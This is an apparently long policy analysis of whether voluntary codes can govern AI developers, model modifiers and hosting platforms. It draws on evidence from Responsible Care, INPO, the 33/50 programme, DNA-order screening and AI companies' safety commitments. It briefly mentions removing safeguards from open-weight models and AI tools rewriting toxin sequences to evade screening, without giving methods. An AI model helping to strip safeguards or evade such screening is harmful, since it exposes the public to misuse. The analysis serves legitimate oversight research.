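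In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2007) review the main criticisms of the approach. Where a risk is potentially catastrophic, starting with the mildest measures and escalating may be too slow. This objection is especially strong for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall dangerous weights released while the regulator is still moving from advice to warnings. Persuasion also wastes time if firms are responding mostly to competition, and a regulator can find it hard to restore a friendly relationship with a firm after prosecuting it. When several authorities oversee the same activity, a firm may not know which one to listen to.

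Some critics think it is unfair for the regulator's response to depend on cooperation, because a firm that causes serious harm and apologises may get milder treatment than one that argues over a minor breach. Close relationships with firms can also lead regulators to adopt the industry's point of view. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups a formal role to prevent this, though critics doubt that such groups would always represent the public.

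Regulators also often lack usable penalties. Baldwin and Black note that British courts often set fines too low to deter calculating offenders, particularly small, itinerant operators with little reputation to lose. Many who modify AI models resemble those operators.

### Norms, shaming and shared practice

Other scholars think economists exaggerate the need for sanctions. Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue that industry self-regulation can work in some contexts, and that economists have overlooked this because they focus on individual rather than group behaviour. King and Lenox describe three ways self-regulation could work. A trade association can embarrass a poor performer, in public or in front of other chief executives. Working under a code can gradually lead managers to see more things as part of their job, such as listening to the people who live near a plant. Members can also learn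 cheaper or better methods from each other, which helps when a precaution is in their own interest but they don't know how to take it.

Braithwaite's fieldwork provides some support. Nursing homes often agreed to make expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Managers said they did so because it was the law or because it was in the residents' best interests. Executives of large companies that had been through scandals cared about their reputation even when the bad publicity had not hurt profits. But the nursing home managers were talking face to face with an inspector about a legal standard, which someone fine-tuning a model at home never does. Even after such meetings, *The Benign Big Gun* acknowledges, people who showed their best side may return to maximising profit.

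Road haulage in the United States, a highly competitive business of many small firms, is a closer parallel to the market for modified models. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham studied its diesel pollution in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*. An earlier report by the same researchers, quoted in FleetOwner's *Are emissions-reducing strategies working?*, found that social and political pressure had not been enough to make trucking associations push for scrapping or upgrading old engines, and that the associations were instead lobbying against a Californian proposal to phase those engines out. Cost was a large part of the problem, since small hauliers struggled to afford the best equipment. A refusal test costs a modifier far less than a new engine costs a haulier, so norms might achieve more among businesses that modify models, provided somebody can reach them.

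### Six conditions

These models and cases suggest six conditions that make self-regulation more likely to work.

1. **The firms are few and identifiable.** Each can then see that its own decision matters, and other people can find a firm that breaks its word.
2. **They share a reputation.** Jennifer Nash, who studied trade association codes, observes that they arose in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. If one firm's accident damages the others, they have a reason to care how it behaves.
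3. **Outsiders can observe their conduct.** English fisheries show what happens otherwise. Baldwin and Black describe a quota system that relied heavily on boats reporting their own catches, with extensive under-reporting and no way to know how many breaches went undetected.
4. **There is a credible threat of something worse.** Firms must believe both that a binding rule could follow and that their own conduct affects whether it does.
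5. **Breaking the code has consequences.** In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King puts direct sanctions first among the requirements for success, followed by clear and impartial checks on compliance. Competition law can prevent firms from punishing each other, so successful schemes often borrow the power of campaign groups or the threat of government action.
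6. **Compliance brings some private gain.** The more a precaution benefits the firm that takes it, the less the other conditions matter.

A scheme doesn't need to meet all six conditions. A precaution that clearly saves firms more than it costs may spread through advice alone, and a strong legal threat can make up for a weak sense of shared reputation. The ability to observe what firms do is harder to replace, because nobody can punish or shame a firm for conduct they don't know about.

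### Upstream developers

The leading upstream developers easily meet the first condition. There are few of them, regulators know who they are, and one company's decision can change the political outlook for the rest. If a developer believed joining a code would cut the chance of the $10 million rule from 30 to 20 percent, it would value joining at up to $1 million. That is less than the $3 million in the simplest model, where one firm's action removes the threat altogether, but it could still pay for a lot of testing.

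AI developers' reputations are only partly shared. A disaster involving one company's model could lead to rules for all of them, but a rule aimed at open-weight releases would cost the developers of closed models little and might hold back their competitors. Lyon and Maxwell note that firms do not always want to prevent regulation and may use it to raise rivals' costs. A developer in that position has no reason to pay for a voluntary measure that would prevent the rule.

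Outsiders can observe some precautions more easily than others. Anyone with the skill and computing power can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards, as Hossain and colleagues did. But outsiders usually cannot tell how carefully a company screens its fine-tuning customers unless the company lets them look. Independent researchers could not check a promise to "consider downstream risks", so a code could instead require developers to publish the results of specific tampering tests, which researchers could repeat on open-weight models.

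The threat of regulation is weaker for developers based abroad. A British or American law can affect whether local businesses use a Chinese open-weight model, but it has little influence over a developer that earns nothing in those countries. Sanctions are also weak, because expelling a developer from a code does not retrieve weights it has already published. Cloud hosts and large customers could refuse models whose developers skipped the agreed tests, though this would work better against a company that sells access than against one that gives its model away.

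Developers of closed models also have more to gain from regulating themselves. A company that screens its fine-tuning customers protects its own service and its relationship with other clients. An open-weight developer gains less from making safeguards harder to remove, and trying to do so may make its model less capable. Self-regulation is therefore more likely to lead to monitoring of closed models, and to tests and warnings for open-weight ones, than to open-weight safeguards that withstand determined attempts to remove them.

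### Thousands of modifiers

Even a modifier that is very worried about regulation has almost no reason to pay for a voluntary measure to prevent it, because one firm among thousands barely changes the chance of a rule. Suppose a rule would cost the coaching company $50,000, and joining a code would lower the chance of the rule by one in 100,000. Joining would then be worth 50 cents to the company.

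The partial participation in Dawson and Segerson's model would not make such a scheme work. Their firms join because each knows that the agreement would collapse without it, and no single modifier could believe that. One factory can also cut its emissions further to make up for another, so the total still meets the target, but a careful modifier cannot make up for somebody else who posts a model stripped of its safeguards, because a malicious user needs only one. Partial participation would still prevent some accidents, since each coaching app that refuses dangerous requests protects its own users.

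People and companies that modify AI models share little reputation. People who hear about a harmful diet app may distrust similar apps, but they are unlikely to blame a company that adapts models for reading contracts. A hobbyist working under a pseudonym can abandon a damaged reputation and start again. Many modifications also take place on private machines, where they are hard for others to observe.

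A voluntary badge for safely modified models would be vulnerable to adverse selection and moral hazard. The companies with the most to hide would want it, and others could earn it with a general refusal test that misses the harms specific to their industry. Independent testers could check models before awarding the badge and withdraw it after a failure, but somebody would have to pay them, and a company that lost its badge could keep selling its app.

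Modifiers are most likely to meet the condition of private gain. A business in the coaching company's position has a reason to test its model regardless of what others do, but many other modifiers have no such reason.

Hosting platforms are better placed to regulate themselves than the modifiers who use them. There are few of them, they can test the models they store, and each can remove an account without its competitors' agreement. A binding rule on hosting would be expensive for them, and the conduct of a platform as large as Hugging Face could plausibly affect whether governments adopt one. But platforms can also free ride on one another. Civitai's ban on models of real people showed that a platform that enforces a strict policy may lose users to one that does not, while the models remain available.

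## What voluntary codes achieved in other industries

Chemical companies in the 1980s had stronger reasons to regulate themselves than AI hosting platforms have today. A few large firms dominated the industry, the public blamed all of them for one firm's accident, and stricter laws were a real prospect. Their code, Responsible Care, is unusually easy to evaluate because American law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined.

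### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers started a voluntary code, Responsible Care, soon afterwards, and the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989. The industry badly needed to improve its reputation. According to King and Lenox, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

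The association made the code a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These covered pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals and relations with neighbours. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, though one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had expelled nobody by the time of King and Lenox's study in 2000.

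Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the association tightened its oversight. At first, only a consultant who added up the results knew how each firm was doing. In 1996 the association set a deadline for full compliance and began giving a board committee the names of firms that were falling behind. Some firms reportedly resigned from the association under the pressure. From 1994 members could also ask for outside verification, and about half had done so by July 2000. The verifiers checked, for example, whether a firm had a written plan for a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan worked. The firm decided who could read the verifiers' report.

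### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Self-selection affects every evaluation of a voluntary code, because the firms that choose to join may differ from those that don't. Suppose that plants in a voluntary scheme cut their pollution by 4 percent a year and plants outside it by 6 percent. The scheme may have made its members complacent, or it may have attracted firms with old equipment that was expensive to clean up. Those firms might have managed only 2 percent on their own. Conversely, a scheme that attracts firms already planning to cut pollution will look successful even if it changes nothing.

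King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code, had higher emissions than expected when the code began, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards.

To deal with self-selection, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between firms. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. This test was weak because it relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms. The results give no evidence that the code reduced pollution, but they don't establish that it slowed progress either.

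The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but the improvement sped up more among firms outside the code. Using firm-level data, King and Lenox estimate that non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by only about 2. One explanation they offer is that the code turned campaigners' attention to non-members. If so, the code may have reduced pollution without improving its own members' performance.

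### A second evaluation

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently. They used instrumental variables, which here are factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes when such factors lead the company to join, the code is the likely cause.

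Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used each firm's membership of the trade association before the code existed as an instrument. These methods are valid only if companies don't pass cleaner technology from one plant to another, and if pollution from older members was not already following a different trend. Their statistical tests found no sign of a problem with the instruments, but such tests cannot prove that the assumptions hold.

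Their working paper covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, pollution per employee was more than 20 percent higher at members' plants than at similar plants outside the code. After the analysis was corrected for firms choosing whether to join, the difference fell to about 5 percent and was not statistically significant, so most of the apparent harm came from the kind of firm that joined. The plausible range for the effect of joining was from a 2 percent reduction in pollution per employee to a 12 percent increase, which rules out a large average benefit. Some versions of the analysis found that joining raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent.

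The 2013 version, which covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, is more damning. It finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, and its pollution intensity by 15.1 percent. Pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase from membership was equal to nearly four years of reductions.

The finding that joining did not reduce pollution is more certain than the size of the increase, which changed a lot between the two versions. The researchers did not establish why joining would make a firm pollute more. They suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that managers treated membership as a substitute for cleaner production.

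The working paper also tested the theory that some firms in a voluntary scheme do real work while others free ride. The dirtiest plants seemed to benefit a little, perhaps because their operators had the most to learn. But the code significantly reduced pollution intensity in only about 1 percent of the yearly observations of members' plants.

### Fewer accidents

The code also covered accidents, and after Bhopal many managers may have cared more about preventing them than about reducing pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

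This is the best evidence in favour of Responsible Care, but the figure is fragile. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a slide presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, shows that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The large benefit appears only when the members' rate is compared with the 4.31 estimated for them without the code. The data contained just 304 accidents, each of which killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and the result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

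The researchers also matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar measured characteristics. From this comparison, they estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, roughly 30 percent of the accidents members would otherwise have had. Even this smaller benefit would save an estimated $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results for accidents and pollution to the costs and benefits to firms of preventing each. An accident brings lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and a damaged plant, and managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety. The code helped by requiring chief executives to sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting toxic emissions often takes expensive new equipment, and many of the emissions were legal, so firms gained little by reducing them. The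 code seems to have been more effective at getting firms to act in their own interests than against them.

### Outside certification and the chemical distributors

In 2005 the association began requiring certification by a third party, rather than relying on self-assessment. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. An earlier version, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), found that members' plants continued to emit more than other plants throughout the period.

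*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

One possible reason for these results is that an inspector who checks whether a company has the right procedures may learn little about how much it pollutes. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a company has a policy for testing modified AI models without trying to remove a model's safeguards.

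Chemical distributors adopted a stricter code in 1991. According to Nash, their association made on-site inspections by an outside company compulsory in 1998 and expelled nine firms that refused. The pressure came largely from chemical manufacturers, because Responsible Care required them to check their distributors. Many distributors also preferred one standard inspection to a different one for each supplier.

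Nash's explanation is that a large company can discipline its trading partners more easily than an association can discipline its own members. A trade association loses fees when it expels a member, but a manufacturer can switch to another distributor. A study she cites of 16 medium-sized chemical firms supports this. All 16 had started to demand more of their distributors, and a handful had dropped some that fell short, even though the code's effect on the firms' own operations varied widely. Nobody has measured whether the distributors' code prevented spills or injuries.

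Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, found a related weakness in the Australian version of Responsible Care. Multinational companies had brands to protect and could wait for the benefits, but small and medium-sized firms had different interests. He concluded that the code needed government involvement and outside checks as well as industry pressure.

### Nuclear power

Supporters of self-regulation often point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, beyond the legal minimum, and the utilities created INPO the same year. By the end of 1980 every American utility that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined.

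INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant, about once every 17 months according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. It has no legal authority over the utilities and relies on peer pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says the utilities accept this arrangement because they recognise that the action of any one of them affects all the others. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known favourable account of INPO, takes its title from the same idea.

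Unlike the chemical association, INPO had a powerful regulator behind it. The NRC licenses and inspects every plant, and it can fine operators and keep unsafe plants closed. Its inspectors at each plant read INPO's evaluations. King and Lenox report that INPO twice took its concerns about a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The utilities also faced less competition than chemical companies, so a firm that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that didn't.

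The industry's safety record improved a great deal. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied unplanned shutdowns at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. Most of these shutdowns begin with an emergency stop of the reactor, which puts heavy stress on equipment and can turn a small fault into a serious one. The average time a plant ran between shutdowns of any kind rose from 26 days before the reforms to 53 days in the late 1980s and early 1990s. On their figures, shutdowns caused by operator error fell from about 49 a year across these plants to about 10, although the plants also spent more time out of service.

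After adjusting for such differences, David and colleagues found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell substantially. Most of the fall came after 1985, and it was concentrated in the plants that had performed worst before the accident. Most of the other plants showed no significant improvement. This pattern is what one would expect if inspectors and peers put pressure on the poorest performers.

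It is unclear whether INPO's inspectors or the NRC's deserve the credit. INPO began work at about the same time as the NRC introduced a programme of control room redesign, better training and closer monitoring. In the late 1980s the NRC also kept several plants closed for years. Every utility joined INPO, which removes the problem of self-selection but leaves no non-members to compare with members, so researchers cannot directly tell what would have happened without the scheme. In an interview published by the American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's representative gives most of the credit to the utilities and shares the rest among INPO, an industry insurer and other bodies.

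The arrangement is less open to the public because INPO does not publish its evaluations or its warnings to the industry. The GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. The GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections, but in 1982 the NRC had cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. INPO and the NRC still cooperate closely, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's latest account of its nuclear safety to other governments.

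After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO's record is evidence for combining self-regulation with binding rules, but it provides very little evidence of what the nuclear industry would have done without those rules.

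### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited thousands of companies to join the 33/50 programme and voluntarily cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The targets were a 33 percent reduction by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies took part. They received public recognition, and the EPA did not penalise those that missed their goals.

National releases of the chemicals targeted by the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme halved a year ahead of schedule, but this is poor evidence that the programme worked. The EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before it invited companies to join, and counted reductions by companies that never joined. The targeted chemicals also included two that damage the ozone layer, which the law was already phasing out.

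Researchers who tried to isolate the programme's effect reached different conclusions. Innes and Sam found that participants cut their releases more than comparable firms did. In a 2007 study, Vidovic and Khanna attributed only a very small part of participants' reductions to the programme. In 2006, Gamper-Rabindran found that participants in the chemical and metal industries had increased their pollution relative to similar non-participants, as her later paper with Finger notes. The findings differ partly because the studies adjust for self-selection in different ways and count different chemicals.

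Other governments have given firms stronger reasons to join voluntary programmes. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican scheme in which a company that earns a certificate can delay inspections and possible fines. They add that European and Japanese authorities can more readily threaten stricter regulation to encourage firms to join. Delaying inspections and fines makes membership more attractive, but it can also leave poor performers less closely supervised, which is one suspected reason for Responsible Care's results.

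### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The sale of synthetic DNA is the closest parallel to AI models that can help both researchers and attackers. Laboratories order custom DNA for medical and biological research, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing each one with a database of dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA.

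Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common way to screen orders. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's capacity. This is impressive for a precaution that costs money, delays some orders and was not legally required. The suppliers had a shared reputation to protect, since an attack with purchased DNA would have harmed all of them. But 80 percent coverage reduces the risk by much less than 80 percent, because a malicious customer can look for a supplier outside the consortium.

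Screening can also fail when a supplier does it. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and that 36 had shipped them. The fragments were harmless on their own, and the test does not measure how often real attackers try this. But it does show that a written commitment to screen is weak evidence that the screening would stop a determined buyer.

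AI has made it harder to screen DNA orders. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins in ways that screening software often missed. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97 percent of the rewritten versions judged most likely to work. Voluntary cooperation worked well here because the makers of a few widely used programs could fix the problem for many suppliers at once. Benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA are a more lasting gap, since their buyers may not need to order DNA from anyone.

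Governments have been moving from advice towards rules, though slowly:

- **United States.** Federal guidance has encouraged suppliers to screen since 2010. A framework issued in April 2024 went further by telling researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The framework relied on the government's power over its own grants, so it did not cover privately funded buyers.
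- **United Kingdom.** Guidance published in October 2024 sets out how suppliers and customers should screen orders, but it is voluntary.
- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states before it can bind anyone.

Guidance backed by government funding can take effect faster than a statute, but a new administration can also withdraw it faster. After this happened in the United States, suppliers that had invested in meeting the 2024 framework had no clear standard to follow.

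### Results across many programmes

Reviews of many voluntary programmes suggest that these cases are fairly typical. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) concluded that most programmes had met their targets, but that only a few had improved the environment significantly more than would have happened anyway. Meeting a target is weak evidence of success because firms and governments often agree on one that existing trends will nearly reach, as the 33/50 programme illustrates. Morgenstern and Pizer's *Reality Check* (2007) examined programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan and found modest benefits, typically around 5 percent.

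Environmental programmes dominate this literature, partly because governments have measured pollution for decades. The table compares the cases described here.

| Scheme | Firms | Outside checks | Sanctions | Background threat | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | 130 to 190 American members | Optional from 1994, covering procedures only | Expulsion possible, but none by 2000 | Stricter chemical laws | No fall in pollution and perhaps a rise; probably fewer accidents |
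| Responsible Care from 2005 | Members of the same association | Compulsory certification | Certification required for membership | Stricter chemical laws | No detectable further effect |
| Chemical distributors' code | More than 120 inspected by April 2000 | Compulsory and on site from 1998 | Nine firms lost membership | Loss of business with manufacturers | Not measured |
| INPO | Every American nuclear utility | INPO's visits, and separate inspections by the NRC | Peer pressure, with fines and closure by the NRC | Strong and permanent | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, but INPO's share is unknown |
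| 33/50 programme | About 1,300 | Public data on emissions | None | Possible later regulation | Disputed |
| DNA screening | Suppliers with about 80 percent of capacity, by their own estimate | Occasional tests by researchers | Few | Growing as governments draft rules | Wide adoption, but 36 of 38 suppliers failed one test |

### How closely these industries resemble model modification

Like the large chemical companies, the leading upstream developers are few and well known. Responsible Care suggests that a code could lead them to monitor their fine-tuning customers, which protects their own business. That example gives less reason to expect that a code would make them give up revenue, or withhold a popular open-weight model, to protect strangers.

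King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because emissions data were public, and they point out that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable record exists of AI models that have lost their safeguards or of the harm they cause. An AI code could therefore fail, as Responsible Care did on pollution, without anyone being able to show it.

The developers of the most capable closed models could plausibly copy INPO. Staff from several companies could test one another's systems and report the worst failures to a regulator. But the scheme would need a regulator with the power to act, and AI companies compete much more fiercely than nuclear utilities did. INPO is a poor model for overseeing thousands of modifiers, because it visits only a few dozen organisations with plants at fixed sites.

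Firms that modify AI models have more in common with chemical distributors, because in both industries many small firms depend on a few large suppliers. The developer of a closed model could require its fine-tuning customers to pass a test showing that their models still refuse harmful requests, and cut off those that don't comply, as chemical manufacturers did with careless distributors. For open-weight models, a cloud host or a large customer such as a hospital group would have to require the test instead.

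Government guidance for everyone who modifies a model would be closer to the 33/50 programme. It would reach many firms cheaply, and some would respond. But partial participation does less against malicious users than against pollution because, as noted earlier, malicious users need only one model with its safeguards removed. DNA suppliers have the same difficulty with customers who shop around, though a supplier can still refuse the next order.

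## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Researchers could test Responsible Care against public emissions data, but no comparable data exists for AI, so outsiders rely mostly on what AI companies publish about themselves to judge whether they keep their promises. The largest developers made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and a further set at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In 2026 the US government added a voluntary review of new models and an accord on internal controls. The newest pledge is the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after King Charles III held a meeting on AI in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. The pledge is too recent to judge what they have done about it.

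### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, research the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

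*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the pledge. The indicators for the security of model weights cover cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

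The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 percent and Microsoft with 73 percent. Apple came last with 4 points (13 percent), though it had signed the commitments only about five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and no company met all three. The companies also scored poorly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34 percent, with eight at zero. This is surprising, because a company that pays people to report flaws has good reason to publicize it.

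All 16 companies described what their models can do, which customers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two to show that they had tested for every type of risk named in the pledge.

### What the scores can show

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its promise on security, say nothing about it and score zero. It might have a good reason to stay silent, since describing its defences in detail could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that the others could have said more without much danger.

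The scores can also be too generous. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet they got full marks for the commitment to identify such material. Palantir earned 4 of its 11 points this way. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

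Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, partly because the pledge is vague. For instance, it includes a commitment to "protect children" but doesn't specify how. A single indicator accounted for OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

The study does not show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Signing early or joining the forum may have improved a company's conduct, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better.

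The same self-selection problem affected the studies of Responsible Care, but here researchers have less data to correct for it. They would need to know what each company did before July 2023, or have comparable scores for companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, setting out what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it without the pledge.

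### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. These commitments were easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

A safety framework is a set of rules that a company writes for itself. In it, the company names severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds at which a model would pose too much risk without extra protection. The company also explains how it will test for those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot bring its risk below the threshold. But each company chooses its own thresholds, usually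 runs the tests, and can rewrite its framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and tracks these frameworks, counted 12 companies that had one in March 2025. The other nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks in the two weeks before the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, which both release open-weight models, had signed the commitments but were not on METR's list.

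Publishing a document is the simplest part of the promise. In December 2025, researchers led by Lily Stelling at the non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would still have scored only 52 percent. In their frameworks, most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept or at what level of capability they would stop development.

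SaferAI's standard was stricter than the one the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitment. It does show how much freedom the frameworks leave to the companies that wrote them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, assessed the conduct of seven developers as well as their documents. It found that only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm.

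### Missed reports and changed thresholds

xAI's draft covered only unspecified future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul commitments, pointed out in May 2025 that the date had passed. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July without a safety report, and published both a report and a finished framework in August.

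Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document for it until about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

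The Seoul text left room for these disputes. Under it, companies commit to being open about how they carry out their commitments, but it doesn't specify how soon after a release a company must publish its report, or whether an experimental version counts as a release. A company can therefore miss what most readers would consider the deadline and still deny breaking its commitment.

Other companies changed their own rules. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It also dropped persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed another change, which the company's summary had left out. The old version called for tests of fine-tuned models, but the new one called for them only if OpenAI planned to release the weights.

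In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change by dropping its unilateral commitment, in place since 2023, not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping training would not help anyone if competitors continued. Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving safety.

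A company may have good reasons to revise its safety framework. Early versions set thresholds for models that did not yet exist, and experience with real models can show that a threshold is in the wrong place. But a threshold restrains a company only if the company keeps it when a profitable model reaches it. Companies can reverse a safety framework much more easily than the voluntary steps assumed in the economic models described earlier.

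OpenAI and Anthropic both gave competition as a reason for loosening their promises. That fits the free-rider problem described earlier. It also suggests that a promise by one company is worth less than the same promise by all the leading companies.

### Government review before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The National Security Agency decides how skilled at cyberattacks a model must be to qualify. The developer of a qualifying model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government helps choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing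 of new models.

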